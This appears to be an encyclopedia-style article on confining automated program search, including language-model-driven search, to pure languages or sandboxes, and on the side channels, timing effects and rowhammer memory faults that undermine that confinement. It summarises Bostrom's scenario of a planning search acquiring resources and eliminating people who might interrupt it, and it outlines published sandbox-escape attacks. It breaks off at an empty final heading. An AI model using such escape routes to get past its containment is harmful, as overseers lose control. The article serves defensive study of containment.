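# Restricting program search to side-effect-free sandboxes, and the side channels that defeat the restriction

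## Program search and the boundary around a candidate

Program search builds computer programs automatically by trial. It generates many programs, runs and scores them, keeps or builds on the best, and repeats. Engineers use it to shorten sorting routines, speed up code for graphics processors and look for new constructions in mathematics. Most of the programs it runs have never been read by a person. One proposal for making the search safe is to run only programs that cannot act on the world, either because their language has no input or output or because they run inside an isolated virtual machine.

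Restricting program search to side-effect-free sandboxes is appealing because nobody has to understand a program to contain it. But a program runs on a physical machine, where it takes time, draws power, warms the chip and disturbs the memory cells next to the ones it uses. How much these effects matter depends on what they can reach, and especially on whether they can change the score the search uses to choose programs.

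### The search loop

A *candidate* is a program that the search is trying out, and the *evaluator* is the software and hardware that run and score it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. A person first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. The system draws earlier programs and prompts from its stores and passes them to a language model, which returns modified code. The system compiles that code, the evaluator scores it, and only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database for the next round. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines search more loosely, as any algorithm that does significant computational work to find an object that scores highly on some objective function. This definition doesn't require the algorithm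 to understand what it finds.

The main families of program search differ in how they generate candidates. Enumeration works through the possible programs systematically, often shortest first, and discards partial programs that cannot lead to a better answer. It can prove that no shorter program exists. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, exhausted the space of 19-instruction programs to show that the minimum length of a certain kind of routine for sorting four numbers is 20 instructions. But the number of possible programs rises exponentially with length. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), exhaustive search in random order had to try an expected 400 million programs to solve a task that takes only five instructions.

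Evolutionary search and related methods randomly change existing programs and keep the changes that score well. The random search in *Stepping Stones* needed less than a thousandth as many programs on that five-instruction task. It also produced a working sorting routine that compares elements some distance apart and shrinks that distance on each pass. Enumeration and random variation are both forms of *blind search*, which varies programs without any model of what they will do in the world.

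In the newest family of methods, a language model proposes the code. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a simple search that fits in a single script and calls the model once per round. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a more elaborate one, in which a persistent agent runs its own experiments between formal evaluations. According to the paper, most earlier systems generate each candidate in one request to a model that has no tools for running code. Because a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about computers, its proposals are better informed than random variation.

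### A search for a fast sorting routine

Suppose an engineer wants the fastest possible routine for sorting three numbers. The search generates short sequences of processor instructions. The evaluator runs each candidate on all six orderings of three different numbers and rejects it if any output is out of order. It then times the survivors over many thousands of runs. All the candidates run on the same machine.

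The correctness of a candidate *p*, written *c(p)*, is 1 if every test output is right and 0 otherwise, and *t(p)* is its measured running time. The goal of the search is to find the candidate with *c(p)* = 1 and the smallest *t(p)*. If the machine works properly, correctness depends only on the instructions and the test inputs. Running time also depends on the machine's state: its temperature, the other programs running on it, and the contents of its cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data.

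Whether six tests are enough depends on the language the candidates are written in. Ullrich and Hack allow no constants, so a candidate can only compare the given numbers with one another. A candidate that sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 will therefore sort any three numbers. If the language allowed constants, a candidate could pass all six tests and still fail on other inputs.

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to search for sorting routines, building them one processor instruction at a time and earning rewards for correctness and speed. Some of its routines are now in a widely used C++ library. The number of instructions was a good guide to speed only for routines without branches, so for routines that had to branch, the team timed the programs on 100 different machines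 and took the fifth percentile of the measurements.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to three elements took only about 4 percent less time than the human benchmark, and its routine for up to five elements took about 6 percent less. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) then presented a hand-written routine for three elements that ran about 6 percent faster than AlphaDev's in one online test. That figure excludes the time used by the test program itself, which was more than a quarter of each total. With that time included, the gap is about 4 percent. A timing disturbance of a few percent can therefore change which candidate wins. Using 100 machines averages out much of this disturbance, but an engineer with one machine doesn't have that protection.

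A search that tries many programs also gives even a rare hardware accident many chances to occur. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs for a task, while a random-search version of it explored as many as 31 trillion. (Timing every program was impractical for the random version, so it used program length as a stand-in and timed the correct programs at the end.) Scoring by time is also common outside sorting. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) points to a very active line of work on graphics-processor code in which measured running time is the reward.

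### Bostrom's argument about searches that plan

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to worry about program search even when the goal is as harmless as finding a sorting routine. He was responding to the suggestion that people should build AI as a tool, which computes an answer and displays it, rather than as an agent, which acts. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the user the best one.

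Bostrom's reply starts with a programmer facing a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The programmer writes a formal test of success and has software search for something that passes. Bostrom grants that such searches are widely used and pose no existential risk, but argues that trouble can arise in two places as the methods become more powerful and general. First, the solution may pass the test in a way that nobody intended, which can do harm even if the software only reports it and a person carries it out. Second, the search itself can do harm. Sophisticated software may plan where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. If plans are judged by how likely they are to find an answer within the allotted time, a plan can score well if it begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating whatever might interrupt the work, including human beings.

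This is only a possibility, and Bostrom attaches a strong condition to it. To conceive of such a plan and make it work, a machine would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's, which Bostrom judged far beyond the AI of 2014. Blind search still has no such picture, but a language model that writes candidates has at least a good part of one, so the condition is less reassuring than it was. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds a reason to expect builders to move in this direction. The methods by which a system learns to act also help it choose its data, decide how long to compute and draw on outside resources, so a system that controls these things will learn better than one that doesn't.

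In Bostrom's second case, the dangerous plan comes from the search procedure, which a boundary around the candidates does not contain. This hardly matters in the sorting example with blind search, where the procedure is a few fixed rules for changing instructions. It matters a good deal in a system like *AgenticEvolve*, where the proposer itself runs code. Containment there requires putting the proposer inside a boundary as well.

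### What can cross the boundary

A *sandbox* is any software boundary meant to stop a program from affecting or reading what lies outside it. When a candidate sorting program runs in a sandbox, its *intended output* is the sorted list, and the evaluator also deliberately times the run. Everything else the run changes is a *side effect*. A file left on the disk and a slightly warmer chip are both side effects, although the definition of a programming language covers only the file.

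A *side channel* is an effect of running a program that carries information or influence outside the intended input and output. The chip's heat becomes one if the processor slows down to cool itself and the next candidate gets a worse time. A *memory fault* is a change in a stored bit that no instruction wrote to. Cosmic rays cause some of these faults, and certain patterns of ordinary memory access cause others. A fault may have no consequence, spoil the output, or alter another program's data. In an *escape*, which is far more serious, the candidate gains control over software outside its sandbox. Side channels are everywhere, but this doesn't imply that escapes are, because a candidate can affect the next one by warming the chip without gaining control of any outside software.

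The direction of a side channel matters as much as its kind. A run can send influence out by changing something beyond the sandbox, or take information in by coming to depend on something beyond it. A short essay, *Side-channels*, argues that someone outside the computer who wants to learn about a computation has much more to work with than a program inside. The outsider can use any physical means, including accurate clocks, microphones and magnetic sensors. If the program is a deterministic mathematical function and the machine computes it correctly, its result can depend only on its inputs. Commenters on the essay objected that processor flaws and memory errors have broken the assumption of correct computation in practice.

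In a blind search, a candidate's effects on its surroundings can distort the results even if it takes in no information from outside. A candidate whose heat happened to slow its rivals could win without reading a clock or detecting its rivals, provided there is a *feedback loop*, a causal path from the side effect back to its own score.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this boundary long before anyone wanted to confine an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Existing protection could stop the service from reading files it had no right to. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on data it had legitimately received. Confining a program, in this sense, means running it so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

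Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* use something that the operating system keeps and that an outside program can read, such as a temporary file. Even the lock that prevents two programs from using a file at once will serve, because one program can hold it or release it and another can notice.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service is supposed to have. Lampson's example is the bill: its owner must receive a copy, and the amount can encode data.
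- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information at all. A service that alternates between heavy and light computing changes the speed of the whole system, which another program can observe.

Covert channels in Lampson's sense are noisy (later writers also use the term for storage channels). But he points out that encodings from information theory can get a message through reliably using any nonzero effect, however small, though at a lower rate.

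The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson dismisses this as impractical, since even reading a disk or sharing the processor involves the operating system. A practical scheme must trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined program calls. To prevent leaks through the bill and the system load, Lampson proposes *masking*, in which the caller decides in advance what these channels will show and the operating system enforces that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Where masking is too inefficient, the caller can accept a limit on how much information leaks per second. Lampson doubts that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

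Lampson's case fits program search imperfectly. His service has an owner who built it to leak and who waits outside to decode the message. A blind search has no such owner, and secrecy is seldom the concern. But the running time in the sorting example is a close counterpart to Lampson's bill. The evaluator has to measure it, and it reflects everything the candidate did to the machine. Masking it would mean estimating a candidate's speed from its text instead of timing it, much as Lampson's customer computes the bill from a published price list. AlphaDev's penalty for length did this, but Mankowitz and colleagues stopped using it for branching routines because it predicted their speed badly.

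### Restriction by language and by virtual machine

Restricting the language can leave a candidate no way to express actions such as opening a file, reading a clock or sending a message. In a *pure language*, a function's result depends only on its arguments, and running it has no other effect that the language describes. A stricter version also requires a *total language*, in which every program finishes and returns a result. Ullrich and Hack's candidates are written in a language about as narrow as a useful one can be, though it wasn't chosen for safety. It has four commands: copy one register (a storage slot inside the processor) to another, compare two registers, copy if the comparison gave "less", and copy if it gave "greater". None of them accesses main memory, and none jumps backwards, so every candidate ends. AlphaDev's instructions, by contrast, include memory locations and jumps.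 Any guarantee made by the language depends on the *trusted base*, which is the compiler, runtime software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

A virtual machine confines a candidate without restricting the language it is written in. The candidate may be ordinary machine code with files and a clock of its own, but it runs on a simulated computer, which a *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, separates from the real one. The operator gives the simulated computer no network connection and takes out only the result and the timing. Existing systems already use boundaries of this general kind. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports that AlphaEvolve evaluates its programs in a distributed sandbox. A virtual machine suits the sorting search because it lets the engineer time real instructions on a real processor.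 The drawbacks are that the trusted base includes the hypervisor and every device it simulates, and that the candidate shares its processor, caches and memory chips with whatever else the machine is running.

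## Searching only pure and total programs

Ullrich and Hack's language for sorting routines excludes side effects in the simplest way, by having no operation that causes one. An engineer can confirm this by checking the language's four commands once.

General-purpose languages cannot be so bare, because a useful program has to read or print something. Haskell, a language built around pure functions, separates pure code from code with side effects by *type*, a label for the kind of value an expression produces. An ordinary function from whole numbers to whole numbers has the type `Int -> Int`. An action that reads the clock and produces a whole number has the type `IO Integer`, where `IO` (input and output) marks the effect. The compiler rejects an unmarked function that runs a marked action. An evaluator that accepts only candidates of type `Int -> Int` should therefore never run one that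 reads the clock.

Ordinary Haskell, however, has loopholes that *Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) aims to close. The best known is `unsafePerformIO`, which runs any action and treats the result as a pure value. In one of the paper's examples, a function *f* with a pure type secretly adds the current time in microseconds to its argument. Calling *f*(3) once and doubling the result always gives an even number, but calling it twice and adding the results may give an odd one, even though the two calculations are equivalent in a pure language.

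Another loophole is the foreign function interface, through which a Haskell program calls code written in another language. The programmer declares the type of the foreign code, and the compiler cannot check the declaration. Safe Haskell bans `unsafePerformIO` but allows foreign calls if their types are marked `IO`. It also disables several language extensions. A bug in one of them let a program put −5 and 0 into a list whose defining module allowed only numbers above 1.

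Safe Haskell allows marked actions, so a program in the safe language can still delete all of a user's files. It guarantees that the types are accurate, so whoever runs the code can decide which types to accept. The strictest choice is to accept only pure functions. A looser one is to define a new type whose only actions are reading and writing files in approved places. For a website that runs strangers' Haskell code, Terei and colleagues wrote a type, in six lines, that permits no input or output.

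The guarantee depends on a good deal of trusted code. Terei and colleagues trust the compiler and runtime, and they also needed a category for library modules that use unsafe operations internally but present a safe interface. About two thirds of the modules in Haskell's base library fell into this category. The compiler cannot verify these modules, so a person has to vouch for them.

Terei and colleagues had malicious programmers in mind. A blind search is not malicious, but it may try every operation the language offers, in every valid combination. If `unsafePerformIO` is among the building blocks, an exhaustive search will eventually use it.

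### A search in a small typed language

Suppose every candidate receives one list of numbers, `xs`. The language has two types, List and Number, and these rules for building expressions:

- `xs` is a List.
- If L is a List, `sort(L)` and `reverse(L)` are Lists.
- If L is a List, `first(L)` is a Number: the first element, or 0 if the list is empty.
- If M and N are Numbers, `M - N` is a Number: the difference, or 0 if the difference would be negative.

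A candidate is any expression of type Number. Type checking rejects ill-typed expressions such as `sort(first(xs))` before anything runs. Sorting produces a new list and leaves `xs` unchanged. No operation has side effects or can loop forever, so the language is pure and total.

The engineer wants the spread of a list, meaning its largest element minus its smallest, and supplies three examples: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [4, 9, 5] should give 5, and [2, 6, 8] should give 6. The search tries expressions in order of length, counting each name and each minus sign as one symbol. These are some of the candidates it meets:

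| Symbols | Expression | Meaning | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `first(xs)` | first element | 3, 4, 2 |
| 3 | `first(sort(xs))` | smallest | 1, 4, 2 |
| 3 | `first(reverse(xs))` | last element | 2, 5, 8 |
| 4 | `first(reverse(sort(xs)))` | largest | 3, 9, 8 |
| 7 | `first(reverse(sort(xs))) - first(xs)` | largest minus first | 0, 5, 6 |
| 8 | `first(reverse(sort(xs))) - first(sort(xs))` | largest minus smallest | 2, 5, 6 |

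The eight-symbol expression fits all three examples, and no shorter one does. The seven-symbol expression in the table fits the second and third examples but fails on [3, 1, 2], where the first element is also the largest. If the engineer had left out that example, the search would have stopped one step early with a wrong program, and restricting it to pure programs would not have prevented the mistake.

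### Merging candidates that behave alike

The language has 80 expressions of type Number with fewer than eight symbols, but they produce only ten different sets of outputs on the three examples. Sorting a list twice, for instance, gives the same result as sorting it once. A search can therefore keep only one expression for each set of outputs and store those outputs. Evaluating the eight-symbol answer then takes only three subtractions, 3 − 1, 9 − 4 and 8 − 2, with no further sorting.

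This method is usually called *observational equivalence*. Two programs are equivalent in this sense if they give the same outputs on all the example inputs. In a pure language, merging them loses no solutions. If a solution contains a discarded expression, replacing that expression with the one the search kept gives another program that fits the examples just as well. The savings compound, because the search builds longer programs only from the shorter ones it has kept.

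The method fails when candidates can change shared state. *Bottom-Up Synthesis of Memory Mutations with Separation Logic* (Ferdowsi and Peleg, 2025) shows this with a search for a JavaScript program that adds the smallest and largest elements of `arr`, which is `[10, 100, 90, -1, 2]`. The correct answer is 99. One solution is `arr.sort()[0] + arr[n-1]`, where *n* is 5. JavaScript's `sort` rearranges the array itself, so the last element is 100 by the time the program reads it.

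A search that relies on stored outputs rejects this correct program. It evaluated `arr[n-1]` earlier, on the unsorted array, and recorded the value 2, so it now adds −1 and 2 and gets 1. Running every program in full would fix the arithmetic but leave a worse problem. If the search has already kept `1 + 1`, which also equals 2, it will have discarded `arr[n-1]` as a duplicate, and no later step can build the solution.

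Ferdowsi and Peleg repair the method by storing, with each expression, the before-and-after values of the variables it depends on. The search joins two expressions only if the state left by the first matches the state required by the second. They proved that this loses no solutions and tested it on 63 programming tasks. Some earlier systems had ignored the problem and searched incorrectly.

The search for a fast sorting routine also should not merge candidates by output, even if every candidate is pure, because two correct routines give identical outputs and the search must keep the faster one.

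### Programs that always finish

The language of the spread example has no way to repeat a calculation, which severely limits what it can compute. Most functional languages provide repetition through *recursion*, in which a function calls itself, but unrestricted recursion lets programs run forever. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015) gives the example loop(*n*) = 1 + loop(*n*). If we treat this as an ordinary equation, setting *n* to 0 and subtracting loop(0) from both sides gives 0 = 1. The algebra fails because loop(0) never produces a number, even though it has a number's type.

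Seo was summarising the computer scientist David Turner, who proposed a programming discipline that excludes such functions. Turner, in *Total Functional Programming* (2004), argues that functions without results for some arguments damage the link between programs and mathematics more than people commonly recognise. The main restriction appears already in Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*: whenever a function calls itself, it must do so on a part of the argument it received. This is *structural recursion*. A function that measures the length of a list satisfies it:

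- length(empty list) = 0
- length(*x* followed by *rest*) = 1 + length(*rest*)

Each call receives a list one element shorter than the last, so the recursion must end. The compiler can check this from the program text alone. Abel and Altenkirch's *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion* describes a checker of this kind, which accepts a recursive call only if its argument is structurally smaller than the input. In a program search, such a checker can reject a candidate before it runs.

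Turner adds two restrictions. Every basic operation must return a value for every argument, so 0 divided by 0 might be 0, just as `first` returns 0 for an empty list in the spread example. And a data type may not contain functions that take that type as their argument, because a program could use such a type to recurse without any function visibly calling itself.

The checker rejects many programs that do finish. Quicksort, for example, splits a list into smaller and larger elements and sorts each group. These groups are new lists, not literally parts of the original, so the rule forbids the recursive calls. Turner substitutes Treesort, which arranges the elements in a tree and then works through its branches. Each version of Quicksort has a matching Treesort that makes the same comparisons, so the restriction does not slow sorting here.

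An engineer can search total programs without a special compiler. The blog post *total functional programming in partial* (2012) embeds a total language in OCaml, an ordinary language with side effects. It hides how programs are represented behind an interface that offers only safe ways to construct them, so other code cannot build a program that fails to finish.

### The diagonal argument

No total language can express every function that a computer can calculate and that always returns a result. The proof is short. Take a total language whose programs each receive a natural number and return one. Programs are finite texts, so it is possible to list all the valid ones in order as *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Suppose also that the language has a computable *interpreter*, a procedure that takes the numbers *i* and *n* and returns *p*ᵢ(*n*), the output of program *i* on input *n*. Now define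 a new function:

*d*(*n*) = *p*ₙ(*n*) + 1

To calculate *d*(*n*), find program *n*, run it on the number *n*, and add 1. The run always finishes because the language is total, so *d* always returns a result. But suppose some program in the language, *p*ₖ, computes *d*. Then on the input *k*,

*p*ₖ(*k*) = *d*(*k*) = *p*ₖ(*k*) + 1,

which is impossible, since no number equals itself plus one. The language therefore lacks *d*. Adding *d* as a new operation doesn't help, because the same construction then yields another missing function for the enlarged language. Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, fits the whole argument into a footnote.

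A general-purpose language avoids the contradiction because *p*ₖ(*k*) may never finish, and then neither side of the equation has a value. Robert Harper's textbook chapter *System PCF of Recursive Functions* shows that a program written to compute *d* in such a language never finishes when given its own number.

The missing functions include the language's own interpreter, because anyone who could write the interpreter in the language could also write *d*. The evaluator in a program search is an interpreter, since it has to run any candidate on any input, so the engineer must write it in a more powerful language than the candidates use. Turner considers this a minor limitation. The more powerful language can also be total, with its own interpreter written in a still more powerful one. A compiler can be written in the language it translates, because it translates programs without running them.

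### Blum's size theorem

A total language can also make programs much longer. In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum showed that there is no computable limit to how much longer. According to *System PCF of Recursive Functions*, for any total language and any blow-up factor, even 2 to the power 2ⁿ, some function has a program in the total language, but its shortest program there is longer than its shortest program in a general-purpose language by that factor.

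An extension of the diagonal argument shows why. Let *g* be any increasing, computable function, and choose a number *m*. Write the following program in a general-purpose language:

1. List every program of the total language with at most *g*(*m*) symbols.
2. On input *i*, run program *i* from the list on the number *i*, and return its output plus 1.
3. If the list has no program *i*, return 0.

This program always finishes, and it differs from each program on the list on at least one input. So no program in the total language with *g*(*m*) symbols or fewer can compute the same function. A longer one can if the language can express finite tables, because only finitely many inputs give a nonzero output. The general-purpose program consists of a fixed text plus the digits of *m*, so for large *m* it has fewer than *m* symbols, while its shortest equivalent in the total language has more than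 *g*(*m*).

According to the textbook, the difference is where the proof of termination goes. In a total language, every program must contain evidence that it finishes, in a form the compiler can recognise, while in a general-purpose language the proof can stay outside the program, in the programmer's head or in a separate document. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) makes the same point about a short program that searches formulas until it finds one of a certain kind, since the time the program takes adds nothing to its length.

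*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* describes a more extreme restriction, a language whose only programs are lookup tables. In that language, a program that adds 1 to any number below 10¹⁰⁰ would not fit into the observable universe, though it takes only a line or two in an ordinary language.

Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, doubling the length of the shortest solution roughly squares the number of programs an exhaustive search must try. But Blum's theorem only shows that some functions need much longer programs. The function in the proof above was constructed to differ from a list of programs, and nobody would search for it. The theorem doesn't imply that sorting routines or numerical formulas become much longer.

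### Astronomical running times and step budgets

A program that is certain to finish may still take longer than anyone can wait. The standard example is Ackermann's function *A*, which takes two natural numbers, *x* and *y*, and follows three rules:

- If *x* is 0, the result is *y* + 1.
- If *x* is above 0 and *y* is 0, the result is *A*(*x* − 1, 1).
- If both are above 0, the result is *A*(*x* − 1, *A*(*x*, *y* − 1)).

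Each recursive call either lowers the first number or keeps it the same and lowers the second, so the calculation must end. But *A*(4, 2) is about 2 to the power 65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The rules raise a result only by adding 1, so a computer following them would need at least about *A*(4, 2) steps. A machine performing a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only a 27-digit number of steps. Another of Harper's chapters, *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, shows that a small total language can express Ackermann's function, because its functions can take other functions as arguments.

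Simpler total languages make running time easier to predict. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied the primitive recursive functions, which are built from basic arithmetic and a simple form of counted repetition. They set out to make precise the idea that the complexity of such a function is apparent from its program. However, knowing a limit on running time in advance is of little use if the limit is astronomical.

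The practical solution is a *step budget*. The evaluator counts the steps of each run, stops any run that reaches a fixed limit *B*, and gives that candidate a failing score. If the search tries *N* candidates on *k* examples each, it takes at most *N* × *k* × *B* steps. Turner describes the same device inside the language. Any program with a known limit on its running time becomes structurally recursive if the programmer adds a numeric argument that starts at the limit and decreases by one at each call. Turner admits that this method is crude and inelegant.

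Each step must represent a bounded amount of work. If one multiplication counts as one step whatever the size of the numbers, a candidate can start with 2 and square the result 40 times in 40 steps, giving a number that would take about 137 gigabytes of memory to store. The evaluator should count operations on larger values as more steps, or limit the size of the values.

A step budget keeps the search from hanging equally well in a general-purpose language, since any program stops when its budget runs out, so totality adds little for that purpose. Totality does guarantee that every candidate has a definite result and, as Turner notes, that evaluation order cannot change that result. A budget weakens this guarantee a little, because a slow order may run out of steps where a fast one would finish. A budget also complicates merging equivalent expressions, because if the search keeps the slower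 of the two, a longer program containing it may exceed the budget when the discarded version would have passed.

### Is the restriction too expensive?

The proposal to use pure languages for protection comes largely from people who need to run strangers' code. In a 2011 talk, Terei and colleagues described a website on which users install one another's plugins, and suggested an interface that accepts only pure functions. Two services for trying out Haskell online, LambdaBot and TryHaskell, already supported only pure functions, with a list of approved modules. Turner argued for total languages mainly because they make reasoning about programs simpler, but in 1995 he also described a choice between security, meaning that every program is known to finish, and universality. He wrote that the field had chosen universality four decades earlier and that it might be time to reconsider.

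One objection to confining the search to a total language is that it might miss the best programs, or find them only in a slow and awkward form. Programmers have long been free to avoid unbounded loops and have mostly preferred the extra power they give.

The reply is strong as far as functions are concerned. In 1958 Kurt Gödel showed that System T, the small language in Harper's chapter, can express every computable function whose totality is provable in ordinary first-order arithmetic. These include almost any function an engineer would want a search to find. System T cannot express the function *d* from the diagonal argument, but *d* is of practical use only to someone writing the interpreter.

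The situation is less clear for algorithms, the methods by which programs compute functions. Turner found, from his own experience rather than a survey, that about 80 percent of the algorithms people ordinarily write are already structurally recursive. He wrote that many of the others can be rewritten that way without loss of efficiency, and conjectured that with more practice all of them could be. He conceded that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is hard to express naturally. *System PCF of Recursive Functions* gives a more pessimistic account of simple total languages. Libraries can hide the awkward code, but underneath there must still be a timer that counts down by ones, which makes programs slower than necessary. A richer total language can avoid much of this, though it is still subject to Blum's theorem.

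For many searches, losing effects is a greater limitation than losing unrestricted recursion. A pure candidate cannot look up data, run an experiment or ask a question while it runs. This does not matter when the goal is a sorting routine or a formula, since all the information is in the input. Interactive tasks have a partial remedy. Turner treats an operating system as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses, and adds a separate kind of data for such streams. A candidate could likewise return a request as part of its output, and the evaluator could decide whether to carry it out. But the candidate then influences the world through its intended output, where purity offers no protection.

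Restricting a search to pure and total programs is a minor limitation when the goal is to find a function, but a serious one when the goal is to find an agent. If the search already has a step budget, purity is the more valuable of the two requirements because it excludes side effects that the budget would not prevent.

### The limit of the guarantee

Purity and totality are properties of a language's *semantics*, the rules that determine what a program means. In Turner's language, two ways of calculating *x* to the power 1,000 have the same meaning. One multiplies by *x* a thousand times. Turner's fast version repeatedly squares *x* and needs at most 16 multiplications. A program gets the same answer from either version, but the slow one occupies the processor for longer and uses more energy.

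The semantics don't specify memory use either. Haskell often postpones a calculation until something needs the result, then overwrites the postponed calculation with the answer. Terei and colleagues note that this is a side effect, though it doesn't change results. Some of Haskell's pure libraries also alter arrays in place internally. A pure program therefore writes to memory constantly while it runs, and the language doesn't determine which physical cells it uses or how often.

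A pure candidate cannot read a clock or a thermometer, so on a machine that works correctly, the machine's physical state cannot change the candidate's result. It can still change the running time *t*(*p*) that the evaluator measures from outside. Purity therefore protects the correctness test *c*(*p*) but not the comparison of running times among correct candidates.

Even the guarantee about results holds only if memory keeps what the program writes to it. The compiler checks types before the program runs, and compiled code generally doesn't check them again. If a stored bit changes while the program is running, the machine may treat an ordinary number as a memory address, an error that type checking would otherwise prevent.

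## Memory faults caused by ordinary memory access

On many computers, a program can change stored bits just by reading its own data repeatedly, because of how main memory holds a bit.

### How a memory cell loses its charge

Main memory usually consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor acts as a switch between the capacitor and the rest of the chip. The cells are arranged in rows, each with its own control wire, the *wordline*. In an *activation*, the chip raises the voltage on a wordline, which connects every capacitor in the row to a *row buffer*. The buffer reads the charges, writes them back, and serves further requests for that row until the buffer is needed for another. Rows that share a buffer make up a *bank*.

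Capacitors leak charge, so an idle cell would soon lose its bit. The standard for DDR3, the memory generation common in the early 2010s, therefore requires the computer to *refresh* every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing a row is electrically the same operation as activating it.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that refreshing is sometimes too slow. Activating a row switches its wordline on and off, and these voltage swings make some cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that it reads as the wrong bit. This effect is called *rowhammer*. The repeatedly activated row is the *aggressor*, and the rows it disturbs are *victims*. Kim and colleagues could not establish exactly how the wordline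 affects its neighbours. One of their hypotheses is that electrical coupling between adjacent wordlines briefly turns on the neighbouring row's transistors and lets charge escape.

The team tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. On three of the worst modules they also measured how many activations it took to cause the first error. The lowest count was 139,000. Their equipment could activate a row once every 55 nanoseconds, so the number of activations that fit between two refreshes is

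64 ms ÷ 55 ns ≈ 1.16 million,

or about 1.14 million after subtracting the time that refreshing takes. The weakest module therefore failed after about an eighth of the available activations, in less than 8 milliseconds.

The effect also appeared on ordinary computers. A short program that only read memory and used no privileged instructions flipped almost 23,000 bits in a 2-gigabyte module on one Intel machine and 59 on an AMD machine. A control program that kept reading a single address flipped none. The row containing that address stayed in the buffer, so the chip activated it once and served every later read from the buffer. Errors depend on the number of activations, which can stay very low even over millions of reads.

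Later chips have smaller cells and fail after fewer activations. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements that put the minimum at about 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power version. At the pace of the 2014 tests, 10,000 activations take about half a millisecond. There is less evidence on DDR5, the current generation. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) repeats speculation that the minimum is around 500, and adds that even harmless programs often exceed counts that low. But *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025) reports that two DDR5 devices, tested with a platform called *REFault* that blocks refresh commands, had cells about as vulnerable as DDR4 cells. These measurements are better evidence than the speculation, though two devices are a small sample.

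### How one flipped bit can void a proof

A proof about a program assumes that the hardware works. A memory fault makes that assumption false, so the proof, though still valid, no longer applies to what happens.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on what the bit was part of. In the search for the spread of a list, the input [3, 1, 2] contains a 3, stored in binary as 011. Flipping the left-hand bit gives 111, or 7. The candidate then computes a wrong answer, but the answer is still a number, so the types still hold. A flip in a *pointer*, a stored memory address, is worse. The pointer now holds a different address, and the program treats whatever it finds there as the list it expected. Type checking has already finished, so nothing catches the mistake.

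*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) showed that a memory fault can defeat Java's type checking. Java systems of the time ran untrusted programs in the same memory as trusted ones and relied on type checking to keep them apart. Researchers had proved the type system sound, in part with machine-checked proofs. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that legitimately passed the type checker, filled memory with pointers to one object, and waited for a fault. They laid out the data so that almost any damaged pointer would make the program treat an object of one type as another. A program that can treat the same object as two different types can use a plain number as an address, and so read or write any part of the process's memory.

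Their estimate of the odds is simple arithmetic. On one machine the program could create 422,066 objects with 249 pointers each, and a flip in any of 26 of a pointer's 32 bits was usable:

422,066 × 249 × 26 ≈ 2.73 billion usable bits.

The process had about 3.92 billion bits of memory, so flipping one at random had a 70 percent chance of giving the program control. The team then flipped random bits anywhere in the physical memory of a smaller machine, including parts the program did not occupy. The program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials with IBM's Java and 112 of 292 with Sun's. The attack also worked with real faults, which the team caused by heating the memory chips to 100°C.

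The 70 percent figure applies to a program designed to exploit memory faults. Govindavajhala and Appel cite an earlier study in which a random error in the code of ssh, a widely used remote-login program, would have compromised security only about 0.1 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the ssh figure concerns errors in code and the 70 percent figure concerns errors in data, but a candidate that nobody designed to exploit faults is surely more like ssh. A fault will usually crash it, make its answer wrong or have no effect.

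In 2003 an attacker who needed a memory fault had to wait for a cosmic ray or get close enough to heat the machine. Rowhammer allowed a program to cause the fault itself through ordinary memory access. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two working exploits. One used flipped bits to gain control of the Linux operating system, and the other escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that let a browser run machine code after checking it.

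### Weird machines

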